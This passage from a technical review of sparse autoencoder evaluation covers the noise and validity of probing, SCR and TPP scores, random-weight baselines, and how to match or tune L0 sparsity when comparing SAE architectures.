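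On nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that this is no more than chance would produce. If the best variant were random for every score and seed, about 13 of the 34 scores would have three different winners.

The variants may also be almost equally good, so that even a reliable score should not separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order on every seed, so they do differ, but lower error does not necessarily mean better latents. The test is therefore stronger evidence that researchers cannot use these scores to choose between close variants than that the scores are faulty. It also did not compare neighbouring L0s of one architecture, such as 150 and 200, which is the comparison that matters most for tuning.

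SCR and TPP can fall as training proceeds, which is a more obvious problem. TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell for all four SAEs in the first set. SCR with 10 latents removed fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 per billion tokens at $K = 50$ and 0.033 at $K = 100$. Chanin treats this as a clear failure, arguing that a score should rise as an SAE trains.

That assumption fits poorly with Chanin's other work, in which training at too low an L0 made a correct dictionary worse. Both values of $K$ are well below the group's own estimate for this layer, so some latents could really be getting worse at separating concepts. However, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL scores all rose during the same training runs. Repeating the test at $K = 200$ would help, because if SCR and TPP still fell there, too low an L0 could not be the reason.

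### SAEs with known features

For the third test, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for *SynthSAEBench*, where MCC and F1 measure an SAE's quality directly. The table shows how each score's ranking of the 35 SAEs from Chanin's L0 sweep correlates with their rankings by MCC and F1.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, $k = 16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
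| Sparse probing for combinations of features, $k = 16$ | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well, although it saturates on single features. At $k = 16$, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 latents removed does not correlate with MCC on features the SAE should represent. On rarer features that the SAE has no room for, the correlation is +0.42, which suggests that TPP partly measures how features mix.

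Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, with the true directions and activations. On SCR with 10 latents removed, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason, which Chanin does not discuss, is that a perfect SAE holds the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing 10 latents also deletes nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. The same reasoning would explain why SCR becomes a worse guide as the test removes more latents.

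Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Dropping them weakens part of the case for very high L0s, since TPP was one of two scores that were best at L0s above 400. It also affects comparisons of architectures, because Karvonen and colleagues list SCR and TPP among the scores on which Matryoshka did best.

Sparse probing is the most reliable score in the audit, but the audit does not show that it is a reliable guide to L0. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, and MCC on this benchmark does not fall when L0 is too high, so a score could track MCC closely and still fail to detect latents that fire far too often. The correlations also pool five architectures, so a score could do well by ranking the architectures correctly without finding the best L0 for any of them.

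Chanin trained five SAEs at different L0s on the variant with halved firing rates, where MCC neither steadily rises nor steadily falls as L0 increases. The correlation between single-feature sparse probing and MCC was 0.00. Chanin attributes this to the shape of the MCC curve rather than to the probing score, but someone tuning L0 most needs the score when the curve changes direction. Five SAEs are too few to show that probing generally fails in this case, but nobody has shown that it works.

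### How tuning L0 inflates a score

Noise matters more when a researcher tries several L0s and reports the best, because the highest score is partly the luckiest. The following arithmetic is not in Chanin's audit. Suppose someone tries seven L0s that are all equally good, and the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest of the seven scores will be 1.35 standard deviations above the true value. For default sparse probing at $k = 1$, that is

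$$1.35 \times 0.009 \approx 0.012$$

The same calculation gives about 0.003 for sae-probes at $k = 5$ and 0.028 for TPP with 50 latents removed. An architecture tuned this way would appear to beat an equally good one run at a single L0.

Tuning both architectures over the same seven L0s does not completely remove the bias. An architecture whose score barely changes with L0 gets seven chances at a lucky score, while one whose score peaks sharply effectively gets one, so the comparison favours the less sensitive architecture. Using the same seed for every L0 reduces the inflation of the best score, because the seven scores then share some of their noise.

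Random variation between training runs can make the problem worse. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds for single-latent probing with a BatchTopK SAE. This is about three times Chanin's figure, and retraining the SAE is a likely reason. With that much noise, the best score among seven equally good L0s would be inflated by about 0.035, which is about twice the 0.017 difference between their BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same score.

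Researchers can avoid inflating the final score by choosing L0 with one set of results and reporting the score from another. Evaluating the chosen SAE again with new seeds removes luck in the evaluation, but removing luck in the training requires retraining the SAE. Testing whether the chosen L0 suits other concepts also requires held-out tasks. With sae-probes, for example, a researcher could choose L0 on half of the 113 tasks and report the score on the other half.

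### Baselines with random parts

An SAE can get a good, repeatable score without learning much. To test for this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random or nearly random. The *frozen decoder* kept its random directions throughout training. The *soft-frozen decoder* could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The *frozen encoder* kept its random weights while the thresholds and the decoder trained normally.

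They ran their main comparisons at an L0 of 160, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
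| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. But the probing and RAVEL scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on RAVEL and all 30 on explained variance. With three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

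The latents of the soft-frozen decoder baseline can also contain a good deal of learned content. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and 0.6 is far above the chance level of about 0.017. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction, but it lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' claim.

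Chanin tested a harsher baseline, in which the encoder and decoder were both random and only a shared threshold was set, to give an L0 of about 125. It scored far below a trained SAE from Gemma Scope: 0.744 against 0.858 on probing with five latents, 0.694 against 0.790 on automated interpretability, and 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. This is compatible with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, who trained at least half of each baseline, because a trained encoder is enough to do well on probing, which never uses the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the trained SAE, its probing and interpretability scores changed by no more than noise. These scores can therefore detect mixing caused by a wrong L0 only if the mixing also affects when latents fire.

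Korznikov and colleagues also swept L0 from 80 to 320 with one seed. The gaps in single-latent probing stayed between 0.001 and 0.07, so an unlucky choice of L0 probably doesn't explain why they are small. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen SAE's score rose to 0.78 at an L0 of 320, while the trained SAE's score stayed at about 0.72 to 0.74 from an L0 of 160 upward. If near-random directions also gain from a higher L0, a rise in the RAVEL score is poor evidence of cleaner latents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new architecture. Using the baselines to choose L0 would require training them at every L0 in the sweep.

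In their original abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised paper, they make the narrower claim that the usual scores cannot establish that features are meaningful, and they describe the work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. As of May 2026, no other researchers had replied in the discussion on the paper's Hugging Face page. Chanin cites the work as complementary to the audit.

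Two other studies support the narrower claim. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Across a wide range of Pythia models, SAEs trained on the random versions often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those trained on the real ones. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares agreement between training seeds with that expected from random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random level. Choosing the L0 where seeds agree most would therefore require a random baseline of this kind at each L0.

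## Matched, swept and separately tuned comparisons, and which variant wins

Suppose a researcher trains two architectures, A and B, at four L0s and scores every SAE on one task, where higher is better. These numbers are invented:

| L0 | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.73 | B by 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | B by 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.775 | A by 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.74 | A by 0.03 |

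B wins at an L0 of 20, and A wins by the same margin at 200. B has the higher average over the four settings, 0.7538 against 0.7525. A has the higher best score, but only by 0.005, which may be noise. The smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit ranged from 0.004 to 0.035, depending on the probing score. The researcher could therefore name either architecture as the winner, depending on how the comparison uses L0.

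### One L0 for every architecture

A comparison at one matched L0 shows which architecture is better for someone who wants about that many active latents per token. For example, a researcher who reads every active latent on a token can manage 20 but probably not 200.

Comparing architectures at a single L0 also takes less compute than sweeping several, which leaves computing time for other variations. Training an SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. With five architectures and five seeds, a comparison at one L0 requires 25 SAEs and 6 to 8 hours of training, while a sweep of seven L0s requires 175 SAEs and 44 to 58 hours.

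The danger is that the chosen L0 suits one architecture better than another, as an L0 of 25 suited Matryoshka on that benchmark. This can happen even if nobody means to favour a design. Someone who develops an architecture at an L0 of 200 will probably tune its learning rate and other settings there too, and then run the older designs at 200 with settings chosen at a different L0.

SAEs with the same L0 can also differ in which latents are active. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tended to have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. They also found these latents harder to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE of width 131,000 fire this often, or fewer than about 80, but 50 of them would add at least 5 to L0. At an L0 of 20, that is at least a quarter of the active latents on an average token.

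### When nominally matched L0s differ

SAEs with the same target L0 may not have the same actual L0, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* shows how much this can matter. Its method gives an existing SAE, called the teacher, a trainable activation function and continues training at the teacher's L0. Most of the resulting SAEs (RSAEs) have an L0 within 1% of their teacher's, and the rest are up to 5% sparser, so the comparison between each RSAE and its teacher is fair.

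The paper's tables also group different teachers by intended L0 and mark the best value in each group. Here the match is much looser. These are the teachers in the group for an L0 of 40 on Pythia-160m, with squared reconstruction error multiplied by 100:

| Teacher | Width 4,096: L0 | Error | Width 16,384: L0 | Error | Width 65,536: L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (L1) | 44 | 3.68 | 55 | 3.07 | 59 | 2.68 |
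| JumpReLU | 38 | 2.62 | 38 | 2.30 | 36 | 2.15 |
| TopK | 40 | 2.50 | 40 | 2.08 | 40 | 1.82 |

At the largest width, the ReLU SAE uses 64% more latents per token than the JumpReLU SAE. ReLU has the highest error even with the extra latents, so the ranking doesn't change, but differences in L0 do affect a claim about the size of the improvement. The paper says that at a matched L0 of about 40, the RSAE closes about 80% of the error gap between the ReLU and TopK teachers. At a width of 4,096, however, the RSAE has an L0 of 45 and the TopK teacher has 40. If we estimate TopK's error at an L0 of 44 from its results at 40 and 80, the RSAE closes only about 74% of the gap.

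On Gemma 2 2B, the mismatch in L0 probably changes which variant wins. In the group for an L0 of 80 at width 65,536, the TopK teacher has an L0 of 80, but the ReLU teacher has an L0 of 127. The RSAE made from the ReLU teacher has the lowest error in the group, 1.329, compared with 1.404 for the RSAE made from the TopK teacher. However, the TopK-based RSAE's error falls to 1.126 at an L0 of 160. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives it an error of about 1.22 at an L0 of 127, which would make it the better of the two.

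The same happens in the group for an L0 of 320, where the ReLU teacher has an L0 of 474. The RSAE made from it has a lower error than the TopK-based one, 0.772 against 0.875, but the TopK-based one would have an error of about 0.70 at the same L0. The paper's main claim, that RSAEs improve on their teachers, does not depend on these groups. But a reader who used the groups to choose an architecture would often be comparing SAEs with different L0s.

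### Reaching the chosen L0

For TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher sets $K$, though BatchTopK's L0 still needs measuring after training.

With a sparsity penalty, the simplest method is to train SAEs at several coefficients and pick the one whose L0 is nearest the target. Wang and colleagues used six coefficients between 0.012 and 0.06 for ReLU SAEs and six between 0.012 and 0.08 for Gated SAEs, to cover roughly the range of L0s they could set directly for TopK. They describe comparing architectures at matched sparsity *ranks*. Matching by rank pairs the sparsest SAE of one design with the sparsest of another, but their L0s may differ.

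Including the target sparsity in the loss controls sparsity more closely, but training then needs a smooth approximation of the number of active latents. The first approximation in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* gave 190 to 209 active latents for SAEs based on JumpReLU and TopK when the true count was 160, which made the SAEs too sparse early in training. In another run, almost every latent fired on strongly negative inputs while the approximate count still matched the target.

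The final method therefore measures the true L0 after training. If it is off by more than 1%, the method rescales the target and trains again, up to three times. For example, if a target of 160 gives an L0 of 168, the next target is $160 \times 160/168 \approx 152$. Each round uses only 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the teacher's training data, so this takes far less compute than repeating a full training run three times.

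The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built avoids retraining by changing the penalty during a single run. It keeps a running average of recent L0s, $\bar\ell$, and compares it with the target $\ell^*$. After each batch, it multiplies the penalty by $1 + \Delta$ if L0 is too high and by $1 - \Delta$ if it is too low:

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \times g \times \tanh\left(10\,\frac{|\bar\ell - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

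The tanh function levels off at 1, which limits the size of each step. The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving toward the target. If the target is 20 and the running average is 22, the error is 10%, $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, and the penalty rises by 0.023% per batch. If L0 is already falling, the penalty rises by only a hundredth of that. Without this reduction, the penalty would keep growing while L0 was still responding to earlier changes, and L0 would overshoot.

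The controller can double the penalty in as few as about 2,300 batches, roughly 1% of a training run on the benchmark, so it has plenty of time to reach the target.

### Moving thresholds after training

Adjusting the latents' thresholds also changes L0, without further training. Higher thresholds make fewer latents fire, so a single SAE can be scored at many L0s. These scores differ from those of SAEs trained at each L0, because the encoder and decoder weights still suit the original setting.

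Raising a trained SAE's threshold to reach a low L0 makes that L0 look worse for reconstruction than it is. Suppose two latents have unit decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and activations of 1 and 0.5 reconstruct an input exactly. If a higher threshold switches off the second latent, the squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. An SAE trained to reconstruct this input with the first latent alone would raise that latent's activation to $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, which lowers the error to 0.16, and could lower it further by rotating its decoder direction.

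It can also make a low L0 look better for the latents than it is. If training at an L0 of 20 mixes features, an SAE trained at 200 avoids this, and raising its thresholds afterwards does not mix them. Similarly, lowering the thresholds of an SAE trained at 20 does not separate features it has already mixed. Scores that depend only on decoder directions, such as MCC and $c_{\text{dec}}$, do not change with the thresholds.

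Changing the rule for activating latents can matter even when the average L0 stays the same. The public TopK SAEs from SAEBench come with a fixed threshold that can replace the TopK rule. The threshold gives the same average L0, but a token that had exactly 40 active latents under TopK may have 25 or 60 under the threshold. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, this difference made the initial copy of a TopK teacher slightly less accurate than the copy of a JumpReLU teacher.

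Moving thresholds can still help diagnose why a probing score changes with L0. A researcher could compare a sweep of retrained SAEs with a sweep of one SAE at different thresholds. If the score changes similarly in both sweeps, L0 probably affects it mainly by changing when latents fire. If the score changes much more with retraining, the learned weights probably matter too.

### Curves over a range of L0s

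A sweep shows whether an architecture does better over the whole range of sparsity levels that people might use. The results are usually plotted as a sparsity-reconstruction curve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from the tension between sparsity and faithful reconstruction. Because of this tension, a lower error at one L0 may reflect only a different balance between the two.

They describe their own work and that of Gao and colleagues on TopK as attempts to improve the whole trade-off without losing harder-to-measure qualities such as interpretability. They therefore trained several SAEs of each type at different sparsity levels. They also asked human raters and a language model to judge the latents.

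The best reason to compare curves is to distinguish a better architecture from a different penalty setting. In the RSAE experiments, when the researchers controlled sparsity with an L1 penalty, every coefficient they tried gave an SAE on the teacher's existing curve. With the target-L0 penalty, the SAEs made from a ReLU teacher had much lower error at the same L0. These two kinds of change would have been harder to tell apart at a single L0.

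The convention has also affected which architectures researchers test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left out ProLU, which is similar to JumpReLU, because Gao and colleagues had found that it reconstructed less faithfully than Gated or TopK SAEs at a given sparsity. That was reasonable for a paper on reconstruction, but it is a risky way to choose SAEs for other purposes, because a correct dictionary can have a worse reconstruction curve than a mixed one. Sweeping L0 does not fix a misleading score, so a sweep should include task scores as well as reconstruction.

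Curves are easy to read when one architecture is better throughout, but they often cross. The results for the SAEBench SAEs on Pythia-160m include a real case. The table shows how much each SAE increased the model's prediction loss, so lower is better:

| Intended L0 | JumpReLU, width 4,096 | TopK, width 4,096 | JumpReLU, width 65,536 | TopK, width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.579 | 0.521 | 0.378 | 0.276 |
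| 40 | 0.365 | 0.339 | 0.241 | 0.170 |
| 80 | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.114 |
| 160 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| 320 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| 640 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

At width 4,096, TopK does less damage at the two lowest L0s, the two are almost equal at 80, and JumpReLU does less from 160 upward. At width 65,536, TopK does less damage at every L0. Part of that lead comes from imperfect matching, since the JumpReLU SAE in the row for 160 has an L0 of only 125. Interpolating TopK to that L0 gives about 0.086, still well below JumpReLU's 0.120. Each entry is a single trained SAE, so the smallest gaps may disappear if the SAEs are retrained.

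When two curves cross, giving the L0 where they cross is more informative than averaging each curve, because the winner on average can depend on the range of L0 and the scale of its axis. In the invented example, the curves cross between 50 and 100. Leaving out the L0 of 20 changes the simple averages to 0.770 for A and 0.762 for B, so A wins instead of B. If we join all four points with straight lines and average over a linear axis, A wins by 0.766 to 0.760. On a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to each doubling of L0, B wins by 0.759 to 0.756.

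Sweeps also take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues trained their 90 SAEs in about 114 hours on two A800 GPUs. Based on the evaluation times they list for each SAE, running six SAEBench tests on all 90 would take about another 132 hours. Using three seeds per setting would triple both figures.

### Each architecture at its own best L0

Another option is to tune L0 separately for each architecture, like any other hyperparameter. Researchers don't normally require two architectures to share a learning rate if they train best at different ones, and the same reasoning applies to L0 if the user has no firm limit on active latents. A separately tuned comparison then shows how well each architecture performs once tuned. It is also the fairest option if the L0 with the least mixing differs between architectures, as the $c_{\text{dec}}$ results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU suggest it might.

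In a separately tuned comparison, the researcher chooses the score and the range of L0s in advance and gives every architecture the same number of trials. The researcher should also select L0 on one set of tasks and report the result on another. The score must peak within that range, which rules out reconstruction error and prediction loss. In the Pythia table above, tuning on prediction loss would select an L0 of 640 for every SAE.

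A coarse grid of L0s also understates the best score of an architecture whose peak falls between two settings, especially if the peak is narrow. In the invented example, both architectures score best at 100 among the tested values, so tuning them separately gives the same result as a matched comparison at 100. But a parabola through each architecture's last three points, with L0 on a logarithmic scale, suggests that A peaks at an L0 of about 112 and B at about 77. The estimated best scores are 0.780 for A and 0.778 for B, which reduces A's lead from 0.005 to less than 0.003.

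The comparison can also hide a large difference in sparsity. If one architecture scores 0.78 with 200 active latents and another scores 0.775 with 20, many users would prefer the second. The chosen L0 should therefore appear next to the score.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, did the first half of a separately tuned comparison. They tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Their detector uses the distance between activations on consecutive turns and how that distance changes around a given move. They applied it to the raw activations and to the latents of eight SAE architectures, each with 8,192 latents.

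At each architecture's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, a factor of 56. Cao and colleagues decided that this would confuse the effect of architecture with that of sparsity. To find a common L0, they:

1. scored 257 SAE configurations on four measures: how well single latents track the board, how well the latents together reconstruct it, loss recovered, and explained variance;
2. found the best-scoring configuration of each architecture;
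3. averaged the L0s of those eight configurations, which gave 219.16; and
4. chose, for each architecture, the configuration with the L0 closest to that average.

The final L0s ranged from 184 to 260. Gated SAEs did best. With their latents, the detector scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% with the raw activations.

Cao and colleagues do not report how the detector ranked the architectures at their default settings or at their individual best L0s, so we can't tell whether matching changed the winner. A separately tuned ranking would have taken little extra time, because the individually best configurations already existed and running the detector takes minutes, compared with 8 to 16 hours to train an SAE.

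Their method for choosing the common L0 takes every architecture into account. It does not use the detector's score, so it cannot favour an architecture that scored well by chance on the final test. But a good L0 for tracking the board may not be good for detecting illegal moves. Two of the four measures, loss recovered and explained variance, also tend to rise with L0, which pushes the chosen L0 upward.

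The average is also sensitive to outliers. If seven architectures were best at an L0 of 100 and one at 1,000, the ordinary average would be 213, more than twice the best value for the other seven. Averaging on a logarithmic scale would give 133. Cao and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to find the configuration nearest the target, so using one to set the target would have been consistent.

The SAEs still differed in two ways after matching. Five came from an earlier project that trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised ones. The SAEs' board reconstruction scores also ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Cao and colleagues acknowledge both differences and claim to have matched only L0.

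### Equal reconstruction error

One can also fix the reconstruction error and compare how many active latents each architecture needs to reach it. This makes sense when an application needs a certain accuracy, for example because the SAE's output will replace the model's activations. Once that accuracy is reached, the user wants as few active latents as possible, since each one takes effort to interpret.

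No special training is needed if each architecture already has a curve. The researcher picks an error and interpolates to find the corresponding L0. The ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160m has an error of 2.60 at an L0 of 122. Interpolating between the other results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* gives these estimates for the same error:

| SAE | L0 needed for an error of 2.60 |
|---|---|
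| ReLU | 122 |
| RSAE based on ReLU | About 51 |
| JumpReLU | About 39 |
| TopK | About 36 |

The paper makes a similar comparison for RSAEs that all start from one ReLU teacher. These RSAEs match the teacher's error with about half as many active latents.

If error falls steadily with L0 and the curves never cross, matching on error gives the same ranking as matching on L0, but the size of the gap can look very different. At an L0 of 122, ReLU's error is about 70% higher than TopK's. At an error of 2.60, ReLU uses 3.4 times as many active latents. Both figures describe the same two curves, so the larger one is not stronger evidence.

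The result also depends on the error measure. At a squared error of 2.60, the ReLU SAE raises the model's prediction loss by 0.404, while TopK would raise it by about 0.37. If we match on prediction loss instead, TopK needs only about 31 active latents to equal the ReLU SAE.

This protocol's main weakness is that it counts every reduction in error as an improvement, including reductions that come from mixing features. On the synthetic benchmark, it would favour Matching Pursuit, which had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. The protocol is good for comparing how efficiently architectures reconstruct their inputs, but comparing the quality of their latents also requires a separate test of what the latents represent.

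### What a comparison should report

A paper is most useful to readers when it includes a table of every score for every architecture, L0 and seed. With the eight numbers in the invented example, a reader can compare A and B at any of the four L0s, draw the curves, or pick each architecture's best setting. If the table also includes reconstruction error, the reader can match on that. Readers would struggle to do all this from a plot alone, and couldn't do it from a single best score per architecture.

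The table should report the average L0 measured on the evaluation data, with the SAE in the form people will use. A label such as "about 40" isn't enough, because measured values on Pythia-160m ranged from 36 to 59. It also helps to report how many latents are active on unusually sparse and dense tokens, since a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE with the same average can differ greatly on those tokens.

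A paper comparing SAEs should explain how each one reached its L0. A fixed $K$, a search over penalties, a controller and a threshold moved after training can all give the same L0, but they are not equivalent. If a controller or schedule changed L0 during training, a plot of L0 over time would show whether it ever fell well below the target, since such a drop may leave mixed latents behind. For separately tuned results, readers also need to know which L0s the researchers tried, which score they used to choose among them, and whether they computed the reported score on new data.

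Width needs the same care as L0, because many latents may never fire. In the Pythia-160m group for an L0 of 640, the widest SAEs have 65,536 latents. About 70% of the ReLU SAE's latents (some 46,000) fired at least once during evaluation, compared with 1.7% of the JumpReLU SAE's (about 1,100). The JumpReLU SAE's L0 was roughly 600, so those 1,100 latents fired on more than half of all tokens on average. The two SAEs have the same nominal width and a similar L0, but the ReLU SAE uses about forty times as many latents.

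Researchers who cannot run a full sweep can still test three L0 settings, such as 50, 100 and 200, to see whether the ranking holds when L0 halves or doubles. In the invented example, these three would show that B leads at 50 and A leads at 200. If only one extra setting is possible, it should be on the side of the original L0 where the claimed winner is most likely to lose.
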